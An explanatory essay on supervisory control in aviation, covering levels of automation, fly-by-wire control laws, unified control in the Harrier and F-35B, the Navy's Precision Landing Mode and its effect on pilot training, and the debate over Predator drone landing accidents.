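# Pilots as supervisors: designing automated systems that people command rather than control directly

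## What does it mean for a pilot to supervise an aircraft instead of controlling it?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it work and intervenes when necessary, while a computer controls it from moment to moment. The opposite is manual control, in which the person continuously moves the controls to correct the machine's motion. Airline pilots take off by hand, switch on the autopilot within a few minutes and supervise it for most of the flight. Operators of power stations and chemical plants supervise nearly all the time.

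People most often argue for supervision in the case of fighter pilots. They argue that a pilot in combat has more urgent things to do than fly, so the aircraft should handle the flying while the pilot decides where to go and whom to engage, using information that computers have already condensed. People have recently made the same argument about those who command AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Judging the argument requires knowing what a pilot hands over to the aircraft, which a single turn is enough to show.

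### One turn, flown four ways

A control loop repeatedly measures a state, compares it with the wanted state and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. Flying an aircraft takes several loops, one inside another. The innermost loop holds the attitude, which is the angle of the nose and wings to the horizon. The next loop out controls the flight path (heading, height and speed), followed by one for the route and one for the mission. Each outer loop corrects its errors by setting a target for the loop inside it. The attitude loop makes corrections many times a second, while the mission loop may make one every ten minutes.

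Take an aircraft flying east at 400 knots, on a compass heading of 090, that has to turn south, to 180. Aircraft turn by banking, and in level flight the rate of turn depends on the bank angle φ, the speed V and the acceleration of gravity g:

rate of turn = g × tan φ / V

At 30 degrees of bank, the aircraft turns at about 1.6 degrees per second. A quarter-turn takes just under a minute and has a radius of roughly 7.5 kilometres.

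A pilot who flies the turn with the stick does all the measuring, comparing and correcting. The pilot pushes the stick to the right, watches the horizon tilt and centres the stick when the wings are tilted 30 degrees. Tilted wings hold up less of the aircraft's weight, so the nose begins to sink, and the pilot pulls back to get about 15 per cent more lift. For the next minute, the pilot makes small corrections. Shortly before the compass reaches 180, the pilot starts levelling the wings, because the aircraft keeps turning while it rolls upright.

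With an autopilot, the pilot can instead turn a heading knob to 180 and press a button. The autopilot subtracts the present heading from the wanted one and multiplies the difference by a constant to get a bank angle, up to a cap. Suppose the constant is 1.5 and the cap is 30 degrees. The difference is 90 degrees at the start, which gives 135, so the cap holds the bank at 30. Once the nose is within 20 degrees of south, the product drops below 30 and the wings gradually come level. A faster inner loop moves the control surfaces to hold the bank angle the rule gives at each moment. The pilot has set one number and can check it against the compass.

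The computer can also make the same turn by following a flight plan. Before take-off, the pilot entered a leg running east to a point and another running south from it, specifying only places and no headings. For a 90-degree corner, the computer has to start turning one turn radius early, so it banks the aircraft 7.5 kilometres before the point and rolls out on the new leg. If a 35-knot wind is blowing from the west, the computer then steers a heading of about 185 degrees to keep the path over the ground due south.

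Finally, the pilot draws a box on a map and orders the aircraft to patrol that area. Software divides the box into parallel legs, and the aircraft turns south because it has reached the eastern edge. The outermost loop might now measure the time since the sensors last covered each part of the box. The order doesn't specify how near the aircraft may go to a border, how much fuel it must keep, or whether it should abandon the pattern to follow something suspicious. Someone has to decide these points beforehand, or the software's defaults will determine what the aircraft does.

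As the command level (how abstract the order is) rises with each version of the turn, the pilot gives fewer orders and has more time between them. But the pilot takes longer to find out that an order was wrong, or that the machine carried it out in a way the pilot didn't intend. The compass shows a wrong heading within seconds, while a poor patrol may become apparent only after something has crossed the patrol area undetected.

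### Sheridan's definition, and where it came from

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contributed most to the theory of supervisory control, which began with robot arms. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) studied how an operator on earth could handle objects on the moon. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to make the round trip, so an operator who steers an arm directly sees every mistake too late and either overshoots or moves a little at a time, waiting after each move to see what happened. They proposed putting a computer on the moon that could make limited decisions of its own under supervision from earth. The computer could then run the fast control loops without the delay, which would slow only the operator's orders.

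Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the idea to remotely operated underwater vehicles that search for, recover and handle objects. In those years, Sheridan's laboratory built a manipulator system that could carry out a sequence of commands. To have the arm unscrew a nut, the operator recorded a few positions and told it to grip the nut, give it half a turn and pull gently outwards. The program repeated the half-turn if the arm met more than a set amount of resistance, which meant the nut was still on its thread, and otherwise treated the nut as free. The operator decided that the nut should come off, and the computer determined how many turns that took. The operator could take back direct control at any moment by pulling on the control arm.

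*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defines supervisory control in a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and actuators. In the looser sense, the computer need only condense data into an integrated display or expand a person's command into detailed actions, even with no feedback of its own. The autopilot that turns to a heading of 180 meets the strict definition. A device that moved the control surfaces through a stored sequence without measuring the heading would meet only the looser one, and it could not correct for a gust that pushed the aircraft off course. Sheridan and Hennessy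 add that supervisors see and act only through the computer, so they may not know which kind of system they have.

The word "supervisory" comes from the office, where a manager gives staff general directives. The staff turn these into detailed actions and then summarize what happened for the manager. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override an automatic door.

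Sheridan's short undated essay *Automation* lists six functions of a supervisor: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. On the patrol, planning means choosing the area and the conditions for leaving it, and programming means entering them. Monitoring means checking that the aircraft is flying the correct legs. If it settles on a heading of 200 when the pilot expected 185, the pilot has to diagnose the cause, which could be a stronger wind, a faulty sensor or a mistyped coordinate. The pilot may then perhaps intervene by turning the heading knob or taking the stick. Learning means using that experience to define a better patrol area next time.

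An earlier version of the list in Sheridan and Hennessy had five steps, with no separate step for diagnosis, and arranged them by how often they recur. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other at short intervals, intervention and new instructions at longer ones, and learning feeds back into planning at the longest. So the supervisor is also part of a loop, but a much slower one. The work is intermittent and depends more on thinking than on manual skill.

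Sheridan expected the human share of the work to change. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history written around 1985 and later republished, Sheridan (2020) observes that artificial intelligence researchers were already beginning to work on planning. He guessed that the last task left to people might be deciding what is good.

### How much automation, and of what

An aircraft's automation can range from giving the pilot no help to taking no orders. Sheridan and Verplank divided this range into ten steps, and their scale became the standard way to talk about levels of automation. The middle column below paraphrases the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column applies it to an invented case in which a storm lies ahead and the aircraft needs a new heading.

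| Level | What the computer does | With a storm ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The pilot picks a heading and flies it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The display marks every heading that clears the storm |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The display marks three headings |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The display recommends 180 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The aircraft turns once the pilot presses "accept" |
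| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The aircraft turns in ten seconds unless the pilot cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The aircraft turns and a message reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The aircraft turns, and the pilot has to ask about it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | A message appears only if the software rates the turn as important |
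| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The aircraft turns, and the pilot cannot refuse |

The scale is useful for a single choice like this one, but it fits whole systems badly. An autopilot in heading mode has no natural place on the scale, because it gives the pilot no help in choosing a heading of 180 and then does all the work of turning the aircraft to that heading.

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with the difficulty by dividing a task into four stages and giving each its own level of automation. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For a fighter these might be sweeping the sky with radar, identifying an echo as a hostile aircraft, choosing to fire at it, and releasing the missile. A designer can automate any of the four heavily and leave the others alone. The heading autopilot has little automation in the early stages and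 a lot in the action stage. An airliner's collision-warning system is nearly the reverse. It tracks nearby aircraft, calculates whether one is on a dangerous course and tells the pilot to climb or descend, but in its usual form leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose these levels deliberately because they thought automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

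*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared two such profiles in an experiment with twelve professional pilots. In each simulated flight, the pilots had to track, monitor and deal with targets. They always did the tracking and monitoring manually, but the targeting was manual, partially automated or fully automated. In the fully automated version, the computer found and identified the target and released the right weapon without any input from the pilot. In the partial version, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots tracked significantly less accurately in the fully manual version than in either of the others. Help with targeting therefore improved their performance on a task they were still doing by hand, and they got some of this benefit while keeping control over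 weapon release. This is modest support for the fighter pilot's argument, since the group was small and tracking well in a simulator doesn't necessarily mean winning a fight.

Debates about weapons and AI often use two phrases from this field. A person is "in the loop" when the process needs that person's input to continue, and "on the loop" when the process runs by itself while the person watches and can stop it. On the ten-step scale, the border falls between level 5, where the computer doesn't act unless the pilot approves, and level 6, where it goes ahead if the pilot doesn't respond. Above level 7, "on the loop" becomes a doubtful description because people can't veto an action they don't know about, and at level 10 the person is out of the loop. The labels apply to stages and tasks rather than to people, so a pilot can be on the loop for navigation and in the loop for weapon release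 at the same time. The computer and the pilots shared the targeting in roughly this way in the partial version of the targeting experiment.

### The fighter pilot's case

In December 2025, users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, discussed Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on how automation undermines the skills of the people who must back it up. One user, Animats, found the paper interesting but dated, and pointed to modern fighters. "The real job of fighter pilots is to fight and win battles," Animats wrote, adding that flying the aeroplane distracts them from that job. Designers of the F-22, the F-35 and the Gripen therefore put great effort into making the aircraft easy to fly.

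Animats's main evidence is about training. Pilots of the Harrier, the jump jet that preceded the F-35B, had to learn to land an unstable aircraft vertically, and many crashed. Naval pilots had to learn to land on a carrier. Neither is a combat skill, yet according to Animats the two took up most of the training time. The F-35's computers add enough stability to make both landings much easier, so pilots can spend their training on sensors and weapons. Animats bases all this on what pilots have said in public, including an unnamed one who reportedly found the F-22 less fussy than a Cessna, and gives no figures on crashes or training hours. Animats states the thesis clearly, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

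The thesis contains two claims, and either could hold without the other. The first is that people should give higher-level commands, such as a heading or a patrol area, instead of stick movements. The second is that people should receive a summary of the situation instead of raw readings. Animats argues openly only for the first. The second is implied, because a pilot who spends the flight on tactics needs someone or something to assemble the tactical picture first.

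Sheridan's history of the field describes computers entering on two sides separately, some between the machine and the display to present information better, and some between the controls and the machine to carry out commands. Textbook descriptions tend to merge the two. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) places direct control at one end of a spectrum and supervisory control at the other, where both the user's commands and the feedback are at a very high level. Cockpits also contain mixed cases. A flight director calculates how the pilot should steer and displays the answer as a pair of bars to follow, so the information is highly processed, but the pilot still moves the stick. In the opposite case, the pilot has the aircraft follow the flight plan automatically but still reads the individual instruments.

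High-level commands and summaries fail in different ways. A command fails when the machine fills in the details differently from how the pilot would have. A summary fails when it omits a fact the pilot needed, and then even a pilot with perfect control of the aircraft will make the wrong decision. Summaries also save effort only for pilots who trust them. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that operators who distrust a system may spend much extra time checking its low-level functions, and that past a certain point they will prefer to do the job themselves.

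Animats's own examples support less than they seem to. A pilot who lands an F-35 by stick is still controlling it manually, because the pilot continuously corrects the aircraft's motion, however much the computers help. Each stick movement has a simpler meaning, so the pilot is giving higher-level commands but is not supervising. Easy landings show that people do well with better controls, but they provide little evidence of how people do when they let go of the controls and watch.

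The comment ends by applying the argument to programming, where Animats expects advances in AI to let users spend more time analysing the problem and less time "driving the bus". A programmer raises the level of commands by asking an AI agent for a feature instead of typing the code, and raises the level of information by reading a list of passed tests instead of the code itself. The programmer can do the first without the second, by requesting the feature in one sentence and then reading every line of the code, though this gives up much of the time saved.

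## How does an aircraft turn a pilot's intention into movements of its controls?

In an older aircraft, rods and cables link the pilot's stick to the elevator, the hinged surface at the tail that pitches the nose up or down. Each stick position gives one elevator angle, but that angle produces about eight times as much force at 400 knots as at 140, because the force grows with the square of the speed. The fuel and weapons on board also change how the aircraft responds. Pilots learn to allow for these differences by feel.

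In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to a computer, which moves the elevator. Engineers can therefore choose what a stick movement means, and they program the choice as a flight control law. In a common kind of law, the stick position sets a pitch rate, which is how fast the nose should rise or fall. The computer moves the elevator until the measured rate matches. In simplified form:

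e = wanted pitch rate − measured pitch rate

elevator angle = K_P × e + K_I × ∫ e dt

Here e is the error, a positive elevator angle raises the nose, and K_P and K_I are constants the engineers pick. The integral adds up the error over time. Fielding and Lodge (2000), in *Stability and Control of STOVL Aircraft*, suggest a ratio of 1 to 2 as a general guide, so let K_P be 1 and K_I be 2. Suppose the pilot asks for 3 degrees per second and the nose is rising at only 2. The error is 1, and the proportional term (K_P) immediately gives 1 degree of elevator. The integral term adds 2 more degrees for every second the error stays at 1. Once the rates match, the proportional term drops to zero and the integral term keeps the elevator at whatever angle the aircraft turned out to need.

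When the pilot releases the stick, it springs back to the centre and the wanted rate becomes zero, so any rotation counts as an error. If a gust tips the nose up by 2 degrees, the errors add up to minus 2 degrees, because a rate added up over time is an angle. The integral term then commands 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and keeps commanding some until the nose has fully returned. The aircraft therefore holds the attitude it had when the pilot let go, although the pilot never specified one. A lasting disturbance, such as a dropped bomb that shifts the balance, leaves the nose slightly off its old position, because the integral term has to supply a new steady elevator angle.

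In a stable aircraft with a simpler law, pilots make up for the missing integral term by adjusting the stick until the response is right. Many fighters are deliberately unstable because that improves their performance, and in these aircraft the integral term helps keep the nose from swinging away. Fielding and Lodge list the F-16, the Gripen and the Eurofighter Typhoon among the aircraft with this kind of law, and write that an unstable aircraft can fly exactly as if it were stable. But if the law's constants are too large, the elevator's delay makes the aircraft oscillate, and if they are too small, an unstable aircraft diverges.

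The pilot is still flying manually, but commands a rotation instead of an elevator angle. The same computer can limit that command to keep the aircraft from stalling, which is called envelope protection. Engineers can also have the stick command a climb rate or the slope of a descent, provided the computer controls the engine or the flaps as well. They have done this for vertical landings and carrier landings, the two that Animats cited as taking up fighter pilots' training time.

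### Two levers in one hand

The Harrier, which entered British service in 1969, has one engine that directs its thrust through four swivelling nozzles. The nozzles push the aircraft forward when they point backwards and hold it up when they point down. The pilot holds the stick in the right hand and uses the left for both the throttle, which sets the amount of thrust, and the nozzle lever, which sets its direction. In fast flight, the pilot climbs by pulling the stick back. In the hover, the wings give no lift, so the pilot climbs with the throttle and uses the stick to tilt the aircraft, which then moves in the direction of the tilt.

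The hardest part comes between the two, as the aircraft slows down and the pilot has to add engine lift as fast as the wings lose theirs. John Farley, a Harrier test pilot writing in *Flight International*, thought that doing this while approaching a moving ship at night and in poor visibility was arguably the highest workload facing any service pilot. The weather rules were therefore stricter for Harrier pilots, who needed a cloud base of 200 feet and 0.9 kilometres of visibility to land vertically, than for helicopter pilots, who needed 100 feet and 0.5 kilometres.

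Moving the wrong lever could cause a crash almost at once. If a pilot in a hover wants more thrust but swings the nozzles 30 degrees backwards by mistake, the aircraft loses 13 per cent of its lift and starts to sink. Half of its thrust now drives it forward, perhaps into a nearby obstacle. A larger error removes the lift altogether. In *Unified Flight Control* (2005), a later history of the research, Farley recalled believing, after six years of using both levers, that he would eventually move the wrong one.

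Scientists at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory, had wanted automatic stabilisation for such aircraft from the start. Hawker, the manufacturer, preferred a simple machine that a pilot could fly without electronics, which often failed in the 1960s. Farley thinks both were right. By 1982 the laboratory had a research programme with a two-seat Harrier, the VAAC (Vectored thrust Aircraft Advanced flight Control). Peter Nicholas and Peter Bennett, a scientist and a test pilot there, had also devised what they called unified control. The pilot pulls the stick back to go up and pushes it forward to go down, at any speed including zero. The left hand controls only speed, and there is no longer a nozzle lever.

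In the version that Farley flew in 1999, the stick sets how fast the flight path bends up or down when the aircraft is moving above 40 knots over the ground. Centring the stick holds the current angle of climb or dive. As the aircraft slows from 40 to 30 knots, the stick gradually switches to setting the rate of climb or descent, so centring it in the hover holds the height. The left-hand lever sets acceleration. A notch in the middle of its travel holds the current speed, and at very low speed a notch further back brings the aircraft to a stop over the ground.

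When a pilot slows below the speed at which the wings can carry the aircraft, the computer automatically lowers the nozzles and raises the thrust. In the low-speed laws that Fielding and Lodge describe, separate controllers handle the pitch attitude, the rate of climb and the speed over the ground, typically each with the same two terms as the pitch-rate law. Thrust mainly changes the climb rate and nozzle angle mainly changes the speed, but each has some effect on both. For example, tilting the nozzles forward to brake leaves less thrust pointing down, so the software has to add thrust at the same moment, a correction Harrier pilots had been making by hand.

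### The 1999 trial

The Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, the laboratory's successor, compared unified control with two less radical schemes. All three removed the nozzle lever but differed in how the pilot controlled height.

| Scheme | To climb in fast flight | To climb in the hover | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Harrier | Stick | Throttle | The pilot lowers the nozzles and adds thrust |
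| Unified | Stick | Stick | The computer blends the laws |
| Mode Change | Stick | Left-hand lever | The pilot selects a hover mode |
| Fusion | Left-hand lever or stick | Left-hand lever | The computer blends the laws, and the stick's job changes from height to speed |

Eight visiting pilots flew six sorties each. They included test pilots from Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which were competing to build the Joint Strike Fighter, later the F-35. Four of the eight had never flown a Harrier. The pilots slowed from 220 knots to a hover, landed vertically on a marked spot, and used a standard scale to rate how easy the aircraft was to handle in each manoeuvre.

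The computer had full control of everything except the airbrake, and a software error could have thrown the aircraft out of control before the safety pilot in the front seat had time to react. So the team added a second computer, the independent monitor. Crews first flew it on many sorties to set the limits of safe flight, and then sealed it. During the trial it compared the experimental system's behaviour with those limits. If the aircraft came near one, the monitor disconnected the system and gave control to the safety pilot while the aircraft was still flyable. This happened when Farley let the angle between the wing and the oncoming air exceed 12 degrees. Gusts could also trip the monitor when nothing was wrong. The team accepted these unnecessary disconnections because the monitor allowed it to try new control laws without making each one safe enough to fly without the monitor.

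Farley made mistakes with the new schemes too. On his first approach with unified control, he pushed the stick forward to move forward, as a Harrier pilot would, and the aircraft descended. With Fusion, he left a thumbwheel slightly out of its notch, and the aircraft crept forward until the safety pilot spoke up. His second attempt at unified control went much better, and he concluded that the aircraft flew best when he took his hands off. His article gives his own impressions but no ratings from the eight pilots. He had also favoured unified control since flying an earlier version in 1994.

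Harrier squadron pilots on both sides of the Atlantic were bitterly divided over unified control, and the opponents included senior test pilots at BAE, the company that by then built the Harrier. Harrier and helicopter pilots control height with the left hand in the hover, and under unified control that old reflex can send the aircraft the wrong way near the ground, as Farley had just shown. He was therefore unfair to put the opponents' resistance down to self-interest and pride in a hard-won skill. He argued more convincingly that the pilots who would fly the new aircraft were still at school and had nothing to unlearn. He expected the military to choose the conservative option anyway, but the Joint Strike Fighter programme chose unified control.

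### What happened in service

The pilot of an F-35B, the version that lands vertically, controls height with the right hand and speed with the left. The pilot can also use a precision mode for hovering, in which the stick's position sets the speed over the ground and centring the stick stops the aircraft. In most helicopters, holding the stick to the right makes the aircraft keep accelerating to the right. Elan Head, a former helicopter instructor who writes for the aviation news service The Air Current, landed a simulated F-35B on a ship about thirty minutes after first seeing the cockpit, with an instructor talking her through it.

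The F-35B has no two-seat version, so US Marine Corps pilots train for about 30 hours in the simulator and then fly alone, with an instructor following in another aircraft for the first five flights. The simulator runs the aircraft's control law, so it responds much as the aircraft does. Mike Lippert, a Marine test director who has flown both jets, told Head that landing a Harrier on a ship at night took far more effort than landing an F-35. He said that even after failures, the F-35's computers help far more than the Harrier's controls ever did. He also supported Animats's point about training, saying the military would rather teach combat than take-offs and landings, but he gave no figures for the hours saved.

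The evidence that unified control is easier to learn is fairly good, but the evidence that it is safer is weaker. By March 2024 the worldwide F-35 fleet had flown more than 811,000 hours with one pilot killed and seven aircraft confirmed destroyed, or fewer than one aircraft lost per 100,000 hours. But these figures cover all three versions, two of which normally land on runways or with an arresting hook, so they can't show how much safer vertical landings have become. Head's article also argues that makers of electric air taxis should be allowed to train pilots in single-seat aircraft, and an industry association paid to make it free to read. Lippert himself gave part of the credit to selection, because military training weeds out weak students early.

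The research Harrier later performed a task that its pilots could supervise. On 16 May 2005, the test pilot Justin Paines pressed a button and the aircraft flew itself to the carrier HMS *Invincible* by satellite navigation and landed. Farley had long wanted such a button for pilots who were exhausted or injured after a mission.

### A slope that moves with the ship

To land, a carrier pilot has to catch one of a few steel cables on the deck with a hook under the aircraft's tail. If the hook misses them all (a bolter), the pilot takes off again and tries again. Pilots aboard the USS *George H. W. Bush* told Seck (2017, *New Carrier Landing Tech Wows Pilots on First Deployment*) that they had to fly the nose through an imaginary box about a foot across.

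Raising the nose slows the descent, but it also changes the angle at which the hook meets the cables. Pilots therefore used to control the descent mostly with the throttle. Jet engines respond with a delay, so a pilot who sank too fast would add power, take off the excess, and then add some back. Navy Times' *Semi autonomous aviation controls coming to the fleet* (2015) describes this three-part correction and adds that steering left or right tilts the wings and loses lift, which calls for another burst of power.

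Engineers at the US Navy's aircraft development centre dealt with this by rewriting the flight software of the F/A-18 Super Hornet. They called the result MAGIC CARPET, and the Navy now calls it Precision Landing Mode. The F-35C, the carrier version of the F-35, has a similar mode. In both, an automatic throttle keeps the approach speed steady. The flaps, hinged surfaces on the wings, raise or lower the lift directly while the nose stays at the same angle, so the pilot no longer has to wait for the engine. If the flaps add 5 per cent to the lift, a descent of 10 feet per second slows to about 8.4 feet per second within one second.

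The software also holds a slope measured from the ship, which is moving away from the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft approaches at 140 knots in still air and the ship is sailing at 25 knots. The aircraft gains on the deck at 115 knots, or about 194 feet per second. For a 3-degree slope relative to the deck, it has to descend at

194 × tan 3° ≈ 10 feet per second

The aircraft moves through the air at about 236 feet per second, so its path through the air slopes down at only about 2.5 degrees. If the pilot flew a 3-degree slope through the air instead, the aircraft would descend at more than 12 feet per second. If it started on the correct slope 3,000 feet behind the aiming point, it would come down more than 500 feet short, in the sea. The software needs the ship's speed to make this correction, but the ship needs no new equipment, according to AVweb's *Software Upgrade Simplifies Carrier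 Landings*.

Test pilots tried two versions, which the Naval Air Systems Command's *First airborne flights completed for MAGIC CARPET* calls Rate and Path. In Rate mode, moving the stick changes the flight-path angle, and releasing it holds the new angle, much as the pitch-rate law holds an attitude. In Path mode, moving the stick makes the descent temporarily steeper or shallower, and releasing it returns the aircraft to the chosen slope.

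An aircraft that is ten feet below the correct path will stay ten feet below it through a perfect 3-degree descent unless the pilot notices from the ship's guiding lights and eases the stick back. The pilot also has to stay lined up with the deck. So the pilot steers throughout, as with unified control, but at a higher command level. Easing the stick back commands a shallower slope, and the computer calculates what the flaps and engine must do to produce it.

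### How much better are the landings?

In the first sea trial, in April 2015, two aircraft made more than 180 touch-and-go landings and 16 arrested ones over three days. NAVAIR's *First sea trials completed for MAGIC CARPET* (2015) reported that pilots had less work to do and that the spread of touchdown points was no wider than before. On the first deployment two years later, the commander of the *Bush*'s air wing told Seck that the spread had fallen by about half. Pilots hit the target cable so often that it wore out faster than the others, and crews had to rotate it. In two days of watching, Seck still saw at least one bolter and several wave-offs, in which the ship sends a badly aligned aircraft round again.

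According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a naval professional association, a pilot might make as many as 300 tiny corrections in the last seconds of a manual approach, while pilots experienced with the new mode often need fewer than ten. In 598 passes using the new mode, the hook missed the cables once. The boarding rate, the share of approaches that end in a landing, rose from 92 to 98 per cent.

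The thirtyfold reduction in corrections comes from comparing a bad case with a good one, so the typical reduction is probably smaller. The article cites Robert Niewohner, a retired captain and test pilot who helped develop the system, for the other two results. It gives no dates and doesn't describe the weather, the pilots' experience or the share of landings at night. The two numbers may not come from the same landings. If they did, a boarding rate of 98 per cent would mean about twelve failed approaches in 598, only one of them a bolter. The rest would most likely be wave-offs.

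One miss in 598 is still very few, and luck alone would be unlikely to produce that result if the true miss rate were much above 1 per cent. The worn cable is also useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's enthusiasm for the software. I consider the improvement in accuracy beyond reasonable doubt, but its exact size uncertain.

The mode helps only when the pilot switches it on. In 2022, an F-35C descended with too little power and struck the deck hard. Its pilot had not engaged the mode, according to Navy pilot Trevor Phillips-Levine in Sandboxx's *The Navy's plan for its next trainer jet shows how carrier aviation has changed*.

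A fully automatic system first landed an aircraft on a carrier at sea in 1957, and its successors work well in bad weather. But according to the Naval Institute article, they can't bring jets aboard quickly enough for routine use. For everyday landings, the Navy has gained more from giving pilots better controls than from having them watch a computer land the plane.

### What the Navy stopped teaching

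The mode made landings easier, but its first version had no full backup, so in 2017 the *Bush*'s air wing commander still wanted young pilots to learn manual landings in case it failed. The Navy began fielding an upgraded version in 2020 that keeps working after failures such as the loss of an engine. New Super Hornet pilots now train with it from the first day, and NAVAIR's *Navy's latest flight control technology sustains safety in the skies* reports a reduction in training requirements of up to 50 per cent.

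The T-45 Goshawk, the jet in which students train before they move to a fighter, has no such mode, so students were spending weeks on a technique they would rarely use again. According to an official cited in *Navy ends carrier landings as a requirement to earn 'Wings of Gold'* (White, 2025), the Navy held the last required carrier qualification for strike students, those who will fly the F/A-18, F-35 or EA-18G, in March 2025. These pilots now make their first carrier landings after graduation, in the aircraft they will fly in service. The Navy has also shortened this training.

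Panella, Roberts and Utterberg (2021) provide some evidence on whether the early practice mattered. For *Skill Acquisition and Decay in Aircraft Carrier Landings*, they assembled records of nearly a million graded landings from 1997 to 2017, almost all from before the new mode. For 134 pilots, they compared grades for practice landings ashore in the T-45 with grades for the first carrier landings in the F/A-18. The correlation was 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the practice grades predicted almost nothing about the later landings.

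The practice may still have been useful. All 134 pilots had done it, so the comparison can't show how they would have landed without it. It also excludes students who failed the course, because they never reached the F/A-18 to be graded. Panella and colleagues also found that T-45 students improved steadily over about a hundred practice landings, and by more than pilots of other aircraft.

A better test is to let some students skip the early carrier landings, as the Navy did between 2022 and 2024. Phillips-Levine told Sandboxx that the groups differed in how they handled procedures around the ship but not in the landing itself, though he gave no numbers. The difference he described fits the critics' case. In 2020, an experienced strike pilot told TWZ, a military news site, that besides catching the cable, qualification exposed students to the traffic pattern, the radio calls and the stress.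 Students don't learn to handle these from software that holds a slope. Critics also worry that pilots will lose the ability to land manually.

The requirement remains for foreign students and for future pilots of the E-2 Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that doesn't yet have comparable landing software. Trevithick (2026), in *Carrier Qualifications Still Happening For A Few Navy Fighter Pilots In Training*, reported that 26 students qualified aboard the USS *Dwight D. Eisenhower* in June 2026, and that only two were strike students, who took part because there was room.

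The Navy has written the same change into its requirements for the T-45's replacement. Its final request for proposals, issued in March 2026, covers up to 216 aircraft. The new trainer won't have to land on a carrier or touch down in practice carrier landings ashore. Students will fly the approach and go around, and they will have to learn the rest in simulators. But the aircraft must have Precision Landing Mode, according to Halldale's *US Navy's Undergraduate Jet Training System*, so students will learn the newer way of controlling a descent from the start.

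In 2026, Lockheed Martin and Boeing dropped out of the competition to replace the Navy's T-45 trainer, and Sierra Nevada did not bid by the October deadline. The only known contender left is the M-346N from Textron and Leonardo. Walsh (2026) reports in *SNC Withdraws From Navy T-45 Replacement Competition* that the Navy expects to award the contract between July and September 2027. The Navy plans to keep flying the T-45 until 2040.

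## Do automated aircraft have fewer accidents?

Precision Landing Mode has made carrier landings more accurate, but pilots using it still steer, so its record is little evidence of how safe aircraft are when people only supervise. Drones are a closer test. In the 2000s, the US Air Force and the US Army flew them over Iraq and Afghanistan but landed them differently. Air Force pilots landed the Predator by hand. The Army's smaller Shadow landed automatically, and the Army was developing its own version of the Predator, the Sky Warrior (later the Gray Eagle), to do the same.

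The crews differed too. The Air Force required officers who had qualified in ordinary aircraft, while the Army trained enlisted specialists who had never flown one, according to The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual*. If the Army's crews had fewer accidents despite their shorter training, automation would explain much of the difference.

### The argument over the Predator

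In April 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, told reporters that automated aircraft had fewer accidents. He said the Air Force had lost a third of all the Predators it had ever bought, and had still left automatic landing out of its budget. The Army, whose drones could land themselves, had lost "an insignificant fraction", he said, according to Stars and Stripes. Young had ordered the Air Force to adopt automatic landing as fast as possible.

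Predators were hard to land. The pilot saw the runway through a nose camera with a 30-degree field of view. Brigadier General Guy Walsh, who commanded the wing that handled take-offs and landings at Kandahar in Afghanistan, compared this to looking through a soda straw. He told Route Fifty (*Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes*, 2009) that a Predator was so light at the end of a mission that landing it in a crosswind was like flying a paper aeroplane.

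When the Shadow lands, a radar beside the runway tracks a transponder on the aircraft. A computer compares the aircraft's position with the correct slope and sends it speed, pitch and roll commands. If a gust pushes the aircraft too far off the slope, the computer sends it around for another attempt. The crew can't see the landing. According to *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), they wait for an observer outside to report that the aircraft has touched down, and then send the command to stop the engine.

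Young put the number of Predators bought at 183 and blamed ground control problems for a third of the losses. *Young Slams AF Over UAVs* (2009) reproduces the corrections that his spokesman, Chris Isleib, then sent to reporters. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in Class A mishaps, the most serious category. Human error accounted for 36 per cent of the 65, and about 15 per cent of the losses happened during landing. Isleib added that the Pentagon had no similar data for the Shadow, so Young's comparison lacked figures for that aircraft.

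Fifteen per cent of 65 is about ten aircraft in fifteen years. Young gave Defense Daily a similar estimate, that automatic landing could have prevented perhaps a sixth of the losses, or eleven aircraft. At 3 to 4 million dollars each, they may well have been worth saving. But even with a perfect landing system, the Air Force would still have lost about 55 aircraft. The Pentagon hoped to cut losses by 25 per cent, a figure that included the effect of better ground stations.

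Air & Space Forces Magazine, published by the private Air & Space Forces Association, defended the Air Force. No automatic landing system was available for the Predator at the time, and the one on the much larger Global Hawk was too heavy for it. The Pentagon had also told the Air Force to put as many drones as possible over the war zones, and the Air Force was keeping 35 in the air at once.

The magazine also said that many landing accidents had come from signal delay, when pilots in the United States landed aircraft thousands of miles away. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a communications satellite in high orbit and back down, so the pilot sees the result of a stick movement at least half a second late. Ferrell and Sheridan had faced a longer delay with their lunar arm and proposed putting a computer at the far end. The Air Force instead had crews at the airfields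 land the aircraft over a direct radio link. This dealt with the delay but not with the narrow view or the wind, and Walsh's crews at Kandahar were already using such a link.

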